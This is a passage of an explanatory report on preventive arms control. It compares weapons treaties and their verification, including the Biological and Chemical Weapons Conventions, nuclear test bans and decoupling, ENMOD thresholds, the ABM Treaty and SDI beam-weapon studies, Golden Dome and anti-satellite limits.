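| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development | Research, industry, protection, and police use of tear gas | Declarations and international inspections |
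| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Testing of any weapon in Antarctica | Everything elsewhere | Observers may visit any station at any time |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear test explosions in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Each state's own sensors |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | All nuclear test explosions | Laboratory experiments, simulation and production | A global sensor network; inspections once in force |
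| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Manufacture, by states without nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear energy; the arsenals of five states | International inspectors account for nuclear material |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Deployment of weapons of mass destruction in orbit; weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Other weapons in orbit | Each state's own sensors; visits to stations on the Moon |
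| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Hostile use above a threshold | Research, development and testing | Complaints to the Security Council |

None of the eight treaties forbids research, and neither of the first two defines where research ends and development begins. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers the freest access, probably because governments had little military work there to hide.

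### Banning by purpose

The biological and chemical conventions rely on the general purpose criterion, which bans or permits any item according to the purpose it is held for. Parties to the biological convention may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory, for example, can justify keeping a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but hardly a tonne.

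The same substance can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

The main advantage of this approach is that the ban covers agents not yet invented. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, which were not on the chemical convention's inspection lists. When attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, it was already prohibited because the convention bans any toxic chemical held as a weapon. States added the Novichok agents to the lists the following year. The Friedensgutachten considers it difficult or even impossible to restrict biological innovation beyond this criterion, because the same discoveries are so useful in medicine.

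The drawback is that somebody has to judge purpose, and governments tend to judge their own purposes favorably. In the late 1990s, the Central Intelligence Agency had a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested to learn how well it would spread an agent. Officials regarded this as defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts disagreed, since the convention allows protective work with agents but makes no exception for weapons designed to deliver them.

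### Banning tests

A test ban allows laboratory research but blocks the step at which designers find out whether a weapon works. It most constrains the development of advanced nuclear warheads, in which a small fission explosion has to compress and ignite a second stage. Designers are reluctant to trust a new warhead of this kind without exploding one. A crude bomb needs less testing, so a test ban is a weaker barrier to a country's first bomb than to its later ones. The United States, for example, dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

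The 1963 treaty left a large gap by not banning underground tests. The nuclear powers continued these tests to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The 1996 treaty closes this gap by banning nuclear explosions everywhere, for civilian or military purposes (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

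Much weapons research remains legal under the nuclear test ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Scientists may compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no such reaction starts. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) note that the US Department of Energy constantly tests its weapons in many such ways.

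A test ban therefore benefits the countries that have already learned the most. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes experts who expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use the opportunity to catch up. The American and Soviet proposals on multiple warheads failed in 1970 over a similar imbalance. In 1996 the countries that were behind signed anyway, but France and China each completed a final series of tests that year before signing. This fits the idea that rivals find it easier to stop once they have learned what they think they need.

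### Banning effects above a threshold

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans only the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, and only above a certain scale. From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and muddy enemy supply routes. ENMOD, which came later, was therefore preventive only for more ambitious techniques, such as triggering earthquakes or steering hurricanes.

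The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out the conditions. The use must be hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party, and its effects must be widespread, long-lasting or severe. An agreed interpretation defines these terms:

- *Widespread* means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
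- *Long-lasting* means a period of months, or about a season.
- *Severe* means that people, natural resources, the economy or other assets suffer serious harm or disruption.

Meeting any one of the three definitions is enough. If an army used an artificial storm to flood 30 square kilometres for two weeks, the flood would be too small and too short to meet the first two, but it could still count as severe if it submerged a town. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses similar words for environmental damage in war but requires all three, so its threshold is much higher.

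ENMOD leaves a government free to research, build and test a weather weapon. *A Sleeping Giant?* reports that lawyers have called the treaty a "toothless tiger" because they usually read it as covering only exotic technologies that no state went on to develop. On that reading, ENMOD could apply to a state that used some scientific technique to set off a volcano, but not to one that bombed a mountainside to cause an equally destructive landslide. Jarose finds this distinction hard to defend and argues that the treaty can also cover burning, poisoning and other simple methods. The parties moved in this direction in 1992, when they agreed that hostile use of herbicides could breach the treaty.

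This wider reading would make ENMOD more useful for protecting the environment in wartime but would do little for preventive arms control, because armies have had fire and poison for centuries. Enforcement is weak on either reading, since complaints go to the Security Council, where five powers have a veto. Interest among the 78 parties also seems low. In 2013 the UN asked them whether to hold another review conference, and fewer than the required ten said yes.

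Thresholds also require measurement, which can be harder than detection. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was still stuck in the US Senate in the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Part of the trouble was geology. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of a test, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the tremor, and commonly used formulas for the two countries' main test sites are

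*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* (Kazakhstan)

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* (Nevada)

The rock under the Kazakh site transmits seismic waves better than the rock under the Nevada site, so a permitted test of 150 kilotons there produces a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and might conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at about three times the limit. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the question. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

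### What outsiders can observe

The earlier a ban applies, the less outsiders can see. At the research stage, they can follow publications, budgets and the movements of scientists. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. During development, suppliers and defectors may reveal a project, and satellites can photograph new buildings but not what happens inside them. Production usually needs larger plants and more material, which inspectors can count. Deployed missiles and aircraft are easier still to observe, because armed forces have to move them and train with them.

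Testing is an exception to this gradual progression because the effects of a large test spread beyond the site. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, though its yield was below one kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. Laboratory work produces mainly knowledge and small samples, which can't be seen from outside. Even an inspector inside a biological laboratory may see only equipment that any vaccine researcher would have.

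How much this matters depends on breakout time, meaning how long a state would need to get from permitted work to a banned weapon. Suppose inspectors make random, unannounced visits at an average rate of *v* per year, and that any visit during a breakout would expose it. If the breakout takes *t* years, the chance of at least one visit in time is

1 − *e*^(−*vt*)

With two visits a year, inspectors would have a 98 per cent chance of catching a breakout that takes two years, a 39 per cent chance if it takes three months, and a 7 per cent chance if it takes two weeks. They would need about 60 visits a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the two-week breakout. Real inspectors would do worse, because these figures assume that they detect a breakout whenever they visit during one.

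Early bans are difficult to verify, but the time needed to develop a weapon partly makes up for this. A state that still has to design and test a weapon gives others years to notice. Others would have less warning where civilian industry already has the equipment. For example, a country with large vaccine plants and a proven recipe could start producing a biological agent quickly.

### The Soviet biological programme

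The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Altmann (2013), in *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security*, explains that governments in 1972 did not think verification necessary because biological weapons seemed undesirable. An army that spread disease risked infecting its own troops and population.

The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, greatly expanded its biological weapons work soon after signing. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme is estimated to have employed about 60,000 people at its height. Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The risk to its own troops deterred the Soviet Union less than the negotiators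 had assumed, partly because planners intended some of the weapons for distant targets.

Evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came out slowly. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed. In 1994, an American-led team that had interviewed families and mapped the cases showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

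The Biopreparat case is strong evidence that a ban on development needs enforcement, but weaker evidence about what inspectors would have achieved. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts kept some rooms closed and answered evasively, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive. However, they had information from the defector Pasechnik to guide them, which routine inspectors would not have had.

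Inspectors would probably have had their best chance of detecting the Soviet biological weapons programme at its factories. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union kept a plant ready to produce anthrax in bulk if war came. Its former director, Ken Alibek, put its wartime capacity at 300 tonnes. A plant of that size, with bunkers for filling weapons, would have been hard to pass off as a medicines factory, whereas research on a resistant strain in an ordinary-looking institute would have been much easier to explain away.

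The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s in disputes over access. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has a system for verifying compliance. Governments must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors watch the destruction of weapons, visit storage sites and chemical plants, and take samples. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of agent.

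This is a considerable success, and no comparable record exists for biological weapons. But the inspectors mostly dealt with thousands of tonnes of material that governments had declared. In 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The Salisbury attack followed within months, and Britain attributed it to Russian military intelligence. A small laboratory effort can apparently escape even this system. Any party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no government has ever done so.

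Verification also depends on the inspected state's cooperation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the Friedensgutachten describes more than a decade of violations and stalled disarmament under Bashar al-Assad. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government cooperated, and inspectors resumed work on site in 2025. Progress is slow, partly because nobody now in office knows much about the old programme.

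In Ukraine, the OPCW found CS in three investigations in combat areas, but had no authority to determine who had used it. Germany and other states also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, although independent confirmation is still lacking.

### Biological weapons talks in 2026

After the Soviet revelations, governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts studied possible checks in 1992 and 1993, and formal talks on a verification protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. Many passages of the draft were still disputed when the United States withdrew its support. According to Altmann, the United States was mainly concerned about inspectors entering biodefence and private company laboratories.

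For the next two decades, political resistance kept verification off the agenda. A working group open to all parties took it up again in 2023 and began negotiating text in 2025. The Friedensgutachten lists three main proposals: a body to advise on scientific developments, a body to promote peaceful cooperation, and a further working group on verification. Even if all parties agreed to the last proposal, it would lead to more talks, and inspections would still be some way off. The Friedensgutachten also reports obstructive tactics by the Russian delegation, which matter because the group decides by consensus.

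The August 2026 session made some progress on questions about the scientific body, such as how often it would report. The parties still disagreed about transfers of biological materials and equipment, because some states wanted easier access and others wanted to keep the right to refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that only five days of negotiation remained before the group had to finish its report for a review conference in 2027.

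The group met again in Geneva on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance. More than fifty years after the convention entered into force, its parties are still working out how to hold talks on inspections.

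### The nuclear testing norm in 2026

The comprehensive test ban has much better technical checks but has never become binding law. Although 188 states have signed it, it cannot enter into force until nine more ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. States have still mostly behaved as if it applied, and only North Korea has openly conducted nuclear tests since 1998.

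The treaty organisation already operates most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories that detect tremors, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. It cannot carry out short-notice inspections until the treaty is in force, but it practises them in the meantime. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries searched part of Namibia for evidence of an imaginary nuclear test, with some playing the inspectors and others the inspected state. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, described the exercise in the Kommersant interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

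Monitoring for nuclear tests is weakest when the explosions are very small. A tester can muffle the tremor by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock absorbs less of the shock. Under ideal conditions this can reduce the signal by a factor of about 70, so that a one-kiloton test looks like an explosion of some 14 tonnes. The United States recently set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn to recognise such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

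The problem has become political. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump had accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. In 2026 the American government alleged that China had conducted a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association finds the seismic data inconclusive. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish either the American accusation or IPPNW's statement that all signatories are complying.

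An inspection could help settle such a dispute, but none can take place because some states refuse to ratify the treaty. The Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary transparency measures at their old test sites in the meantime, an idea that some governments dismissed as premature in 2005. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems also threatened the monitoring work.

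### How intrusive inspection would have to be

Altmann expects verification to become harder as weapons get smaller and the equipment for making them gets cheaper. Inspectors at military bases and test ranges could still enforce a ban on very small missiles. To enforce a ban on biological weapons work in established institutions, they would have to enter military and industrial laboratories and take samples. If anyone could make new agents with cheap tabletop equipment, inspectors would need the right to go anywhere at any time, in nearly every country. Numerical limits would be even harder to verify. In Altmann's example, the United States, Russia and China are each allowed 150,000 armed robots between half a millimetre and two centimetres long, which nobody could realistically count.

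He thinks governments are unlikely to accept such inspections, because armed forces want to keep their technologies, specifications and software secret. Companies fear industrial espionage, and citizens may object to searches of private premises. Petermann and colleagues add that trade secrets are especially sensitive during research and development, which is when preventive arms control would require access to them.

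If states refuse, Altmann sees two alternatives. They can keep the current international system and accept unregulated arms races, or they can gradually transfer the legitimate use of force to a democratised United Nations, much as citizens leave it to the police. He concedes that many people consider the second idea illusory. The choice may be less stark, since partial checks can still make cheating harder and riskier, and an early ban with a long breakout time does not need daily searches.

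Companies' objections to inspection also vary by industry. The main American chemical manufacturers' association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped develop its inspection procedures. The convention allows "managed access", in which the host covers sensitive equipment, and instruments that show only whether a sample matches a listed chemical. American drug companies were far more wary of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. A few living cells from a fermenter may be enough to regrow the strain on which a company's whole process depends, whereas a chemical sample reveals a product.

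## Missile defence and weapons in space

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty using satellites and other intelligence equipment. They didn't need inspectors in laboratories or factories, because a defence against long-range missiles required huge radars that took years to build. The treaty followed an early public assessment of missile defence by physicists, who still argue with governments about the technology almost sixty years later.

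### The 1968 argument

According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), President Lyndon Johnson proposed strict limits on missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, but Kosygin refused. Three months later the United States announced Sentinel, a "thin" national defence against an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack.

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had advised the US government on weapons, criticised missile defence systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued first that an attacker could overwhelm the defence. A long-range missile spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so it can release balloons that travel alongside the warhead and look the same on radar. The attacker can also scatter fine wires that reflect radar signals, or explode a warhead high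 up to blind the radar. Air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warhead once they re-enter the atmosphere, but the defender then has only seconds left and can protect only a small area.

They also argued that defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles. Suppose a Soviet planner wants 50 warheads to reach their targets and fears that the American defence might stop half of any attack. The planner will ask for 100 warheads. If the defence stops only a tenth of them, 90 will arrive, and the United States will be worse off than if it had built no defence.

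In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. Talks with the Soviet Union began that November, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972.

Scholars disagree about how much the scientists contributed. Dickow and colleagues give much of the credit to a network of scientists and nuclear strategists who persuaded American officials that a race in defences would harm the United States even though it was ahead. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union through scientific exchanges. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains the treaty more broadly, arguing that its supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes that Henry Kissinger, who later defended the treaty, had not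 intended such strict limits early in Nixon's presidency.

The technology was also disappointing. The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and decided to close it in 1976 because it was expensive to run and could do little. The scientists' argument would probably have had less success if the defence had worked.

### How the treaty reached into development

The ABM Treaty (1972) forbids each side to defend its whole territory or to "provide a base for such a defense". It originally allowed each side two sites with up to 100 launchers each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

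The main preventive rule of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was Article V, in which each party promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The rule guarded against breakout, meaning the rapid deployment of a nationwide defence. A fixed site with large radars gives the other party years of warning, but a state could build mobile launchers out of sight and deploy them quickly, and interceptors in orbit would cover the whole country from the start.

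Other articles blocked less obvious ways of building a missile defence. Neither side could test an air-defence missile against a long-range missile. Each had to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.

The treaty did not restrict research. American negotiators understood development to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests. Their Soviet counterparts implicitly accepted this, but the two sides never wrote down an agreed definition.

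The negotiators also had to deal with weapons that did not yet exist. Article II defines an ABM system by its function, countering strategic ballistic missiles, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), covers future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created one that could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar, the two sides would have to discuss and agree on specific limits. On the traditional reading, the rules were as follows.

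| Activity | Fixed systems on land | Systems at sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Forbidden |
| Deploying interceptors, launchers and radars | Allowed within the numerical limits | Forbidden |
| Deploying systems based on new physical principles | Forbidden without further agreement | Forbidden |

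Verifying the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from a distance worked fairly well. In 1983 the United States revealed that its satellites had detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, roughly 800 kilometres from the nearest border. It took until 1989 for the Soviet Union to admit that the radar violated the treaty and promise to dismantle it.

### The dispute over beams in space

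In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied space-based lasers and particle beams, among other weapons. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such beams but not deploy them.

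Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for this "broad" reading. He treated Article II's list of interceptors, launchers and radars as complete, so in his view lasers were not ABM systems under the treaty and Article V did not apply to them. Only Agreed Statement D applied to them, and it restricted deployment. Sofaer added that Statement D would have been redundant if the rest of the treaty already covered new technologies.

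Defenders of the traditional, "narrow" reading replied that the word "currently" made the list a set of examples. Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems". American records of the talks also show that in September 1971 a Soviet negotiator agreed that Article V would cover "any type of present or future components". The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn relied on what Nixon's officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer conceded that some of those officials had implied the narrow reading.

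The evidence for the narrow reading is much stronger. The negotiators could have prevented the dispute by naming lasers in Article V. They left the treaty ambiguous because the American team had orders not to discuss which new technologies might be useful, since the United States had a secret laser programme.

Reagan declared the broad reading of the ABM Treaty fully justified but kept SDI within the narrow one as a matter of policy. His adviser Nitze (1985) had urged him to reassure Congress and America's allies on this point. Supporters of SDI disliked the compromise. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that important projects needed long planning, which could begin only if the government adopted the broad reading.

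The dispute also affected other negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed on deep cuts in missiles. Gorbachev wanted tests of space-based defences confined to laboratories, Reagan refused, and the summit failed. In 1987 Congress blocked tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and in 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration formally restored that reading.

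### What the physicists found in 1987

In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) repeated the 1968 argument against Reagan's plan. They thought the plan was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and expected it to cause a major expansion of the arms race. The American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional association, then convened a panel to examine beam weapons. Its members received classified briefings, which gave them better information than most outside assessors have. They published the 424-page *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* in April 1987.

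The panel's central measure was brightness, the power a weapon can concentrate in a narrow beam. To protect the whole country, the beams would have to destroy missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines burn. According to Physics Today, the panel found that the brightness required for this exceeded the state of the art "by orders of magnitude". The Scientist put the necessary improvements at factors of 100 to 1 million or more. Hydrogen fluoride lasers needed at least 100 times more power, and excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse.

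A simplified calculation illustrates the factor of 100. A laser beam spreads by the same formula as the microwave beam in the earlier example, with the mirror's diameter in place of the antenna's. At a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, a beam from a 10-metre mirror is about 27 centimetres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. A 20-megawatt laser would deliver about 35 kilowatts per square centimetre at that distance. If the missile's skin fails after absorbing 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, the laser would destroy the missile in about 0.3 seconds.

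A laser with a hundredth of the power would need about 30 seconds per missile. It could destroy only six to ten missiles in the three to five minutes before their engines burn out, while the Soviet Union could launch hundreds at once.

The panel concluded that even in the best circumstances, the United States would need a decade or more of intensive research before it could make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work and survive an attack.

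Supporters of SDI considered this too pessimistic. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987), Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory argued with the panel's chairmen, Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel. Canavan had written a 70-page paper on beam weapons that described what he saw as inconsistencies in the report, and more than 50 members of Congress asked him to answer the panel's rebuttal. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the panel treated all lasers alike and overlooked rapid progress, for example in particle accelerators. The first objection is weak because the panel gave very different figures for different lasers.

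Events have supported the panel's caution. In 2010 a laser aboard a converted Boeing 747 destroyed a short-range missile during its boost phase, but the Pentagon soon cancelled the programme, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to enemy territory. No country is known to have put into orbit a laser that can destroy long-range missiles.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, looked at whole defence systems. In *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), it judged that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent this. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the office added that nobody could test the control software in a realistic nuclear attack, so there was a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically when first needed.

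Altmann counts these studies, along with SDI's own research results, among the important reasons the United States turned away from beam weapons and the goal of full protection. However, according to Physics Today, George Pake, who led the APS report's review committee, noted when he submitted the report that SDI's managers were already emphasising weapons that destroy missiles by collision. The APS study therefore cannot have started that shift, though it may have made it harder to reverse. The decline of the Soviet threat also weakened support for a full shield.

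In 1991 President George H. W. Bush limited the programme's aim to stopping small attacks. His plan still included about 1,000 interceptors in orbit, so the scientists had more influence over which weapon the United States chose than over whether it should put weapons in space.

### The case for missile defence

The moral case for missile defence is older than SDI. Reason's *Ending Missile MADness* (1979) argued that a country able to destroy missiles in flight would no longer have to threaten to annihilate the other side's population. Deterrence also does not protect against an accidental launch or a leader who does not fear retaliation. Even a defence that let some missiles through could make an attacker less confident of success.

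The practical case for missile defence is strongest against small attacks and conventional warheads. Israel stopped 80 to 85 per cent of Iran's missiles in 2024, according to independent experts whom Altmann cites. Stopping that share saves many lives when the warheads are conventional.

A defence against nuclear warheads must be far more reliable because each warhead can destroy much of a city. If a defence has an independent 85 per cent chance of stopping each of ten warheads, its chance of stopping all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. A defence with an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 warheads has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. These figures leave out decoys and the possibility that one fault disables the entire system.

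Supporters and critics of missile defence can agree on the test Nitze proposed in 1985, which requires a defence to be effective, survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. The last condition addresses the arms race, because a rival gains little by building more missiles if the defender can offset them more cheaply.

### From withdrawal to the 2025 shield

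In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles, a threat its negotiators had not had in mind. He then ordered the deployment of interceptors in Alaska and California by 2004. Rathjens and Kaysen compared this to Johnson's decision in 1967, and suspected that both presidents were thinking of the next election.

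The ground-based system grew to 44 interceptors, which have hit their targets in just over half of their tests. Russia and China developed hypersonic glide vehicles to get around American defences, which fits the 1968 prediction that defences would provoke new means of attack. However, American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after the withdrawal instead of surging, so the prediction was at best half right for a small defence.

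In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against all kinds of missiles. The plan, later named Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. The order also guarantees that the United States will still be able to retaliate with its own missiles, which would have to get past any Russian or Chinese defences. Altmann thinks this one-sided advantage is unattainable because Russia and China will do all they can to preserve their own ability to retaliate.

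In early 2025, an APS panel led by the physicist Frederick Lamb published a study on defending the United States against long-range missiles from North Korea. The panel was sceptical even about this much smaller task, estimating that countering ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

The number is so large because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any given moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. An interceptor that could travel 500 kilometres before the missile's engines burn out would cover about 785,000 square kilometres, or roughly 1/650 of the Earth's surface. Keeping one interceptor within reach of a launch site at all times would take about 650 evenly spread interceptors, and ten simultaneous launches would require 6,500. The panel's figure is higher because solid-fuel missiles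 burn out quickly, which leaves less time to reach them. Each additional missile at the same site requires hundreds more interceptors, so the system would probably fail Nitze's cost test.

Supporters of an orbiting missile defence can point out that launching satellites has become much cheaper since the 1980s and that computers and sensors have improved greatly. These changes make such a defence more affordable, but at any moment most of its satellites would still be too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile fired from there.

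In May 2025 Trump put the cost of the Golden Dome missile defence system at $175 billion and promised that it would be working by the end of his term, in January 2029. Also in May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years for a system designed to stop one or two North Korean missiles. Congress provided about $25 billion in July, and the Space Force awarded its first contracts for prototype interceptors in November. No treaty prohibits the programme, since the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

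### Anti-satellite weapons and Mutschler's conditions

Governments have never agreed on a comparable treaty for anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1968. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about his concern over the tests. The letter led to talks that the New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* calls the one major American attempt to negotiate limits, but they ended in 1979 without an agreement. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia proposed eliminating existing anti-satellite programmes in 1992, also without result.

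The political scientist Max Mutschler compared the two cases in his 2013 book *Arms Control in Space*. The Space Review (2014) summarises his conditions for an agreement as interest, power and knowledge. States must come to see cooperation as better than an arms race, gain about equally from the agreement, and be able to verify compliance.

Mutschler, Dickow and Hansel explain the first condition with two simple games. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

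| Outcome for a state | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the rival holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

Dickow and colleagues argue that the superpowers were in a deadlock over missile defence until the mid-1960s, and that the scientists helped turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. In a deadlock, both states prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Both prefer restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but each fears that the other will cheat. They can still cooperate if each responds to cheating in kind, and weapons take long enough to develop that they have time to respond.

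The ABM Treaty also met the other conditions. Large radars were visible from space, and the treaty classified missiles and radars by what their owner had built or tested them for. The United States was ahead in missile defence, but the Soviet Union was building new heavy missiles that the Americans wanted to limit, so each side could gain from negotiating over both at once.

Anti-satellite weapons meet these conditions less well. Most governments understand that debris from destroyed satellites endangers every country's satellites, but they disagree about what counts as a weapon. A draft treaty that China and Russia revised in 2014 would have banned placing weapons in space but did not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. A month later China carried out a test that it described as missile defence and the United States described as an anti-satellite weapon test.

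An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can usually hit a satellite in low orbit. In 2008 the United States used a modified missile defence interceptor to destroy one of its own failing satellites. A ban on anti-satellite hardware would therefore also limit missile defence, a restriction the United States has been unwilling to accept since it left the ABM Treaty.

Governments have made more progress on limiting tests that create debris. In April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments, the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Several dozen countries have since made the same pledge, though Russia and China have not. The pledge doesn't require countries to agree on what a space weapon is, and they can readily detect a breach because the fragments remain in orbit.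 But a state can still develop and deploy anti-satellite missiles without breaking the pledge, and can practise by aiming them to miss.

Mutschler's conditions fit both cases, but two cases are a small sample, and the first condition is partly circular because it is hard to show that states had learned to prefer restraint without pointing to the agreement they made. The condition is more useful for explaining why the ABM Treaty ended. In 2001 the United States could verify compliance with the treaty as well as before, but its government had stopped believing that restraint made the country safer.

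## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

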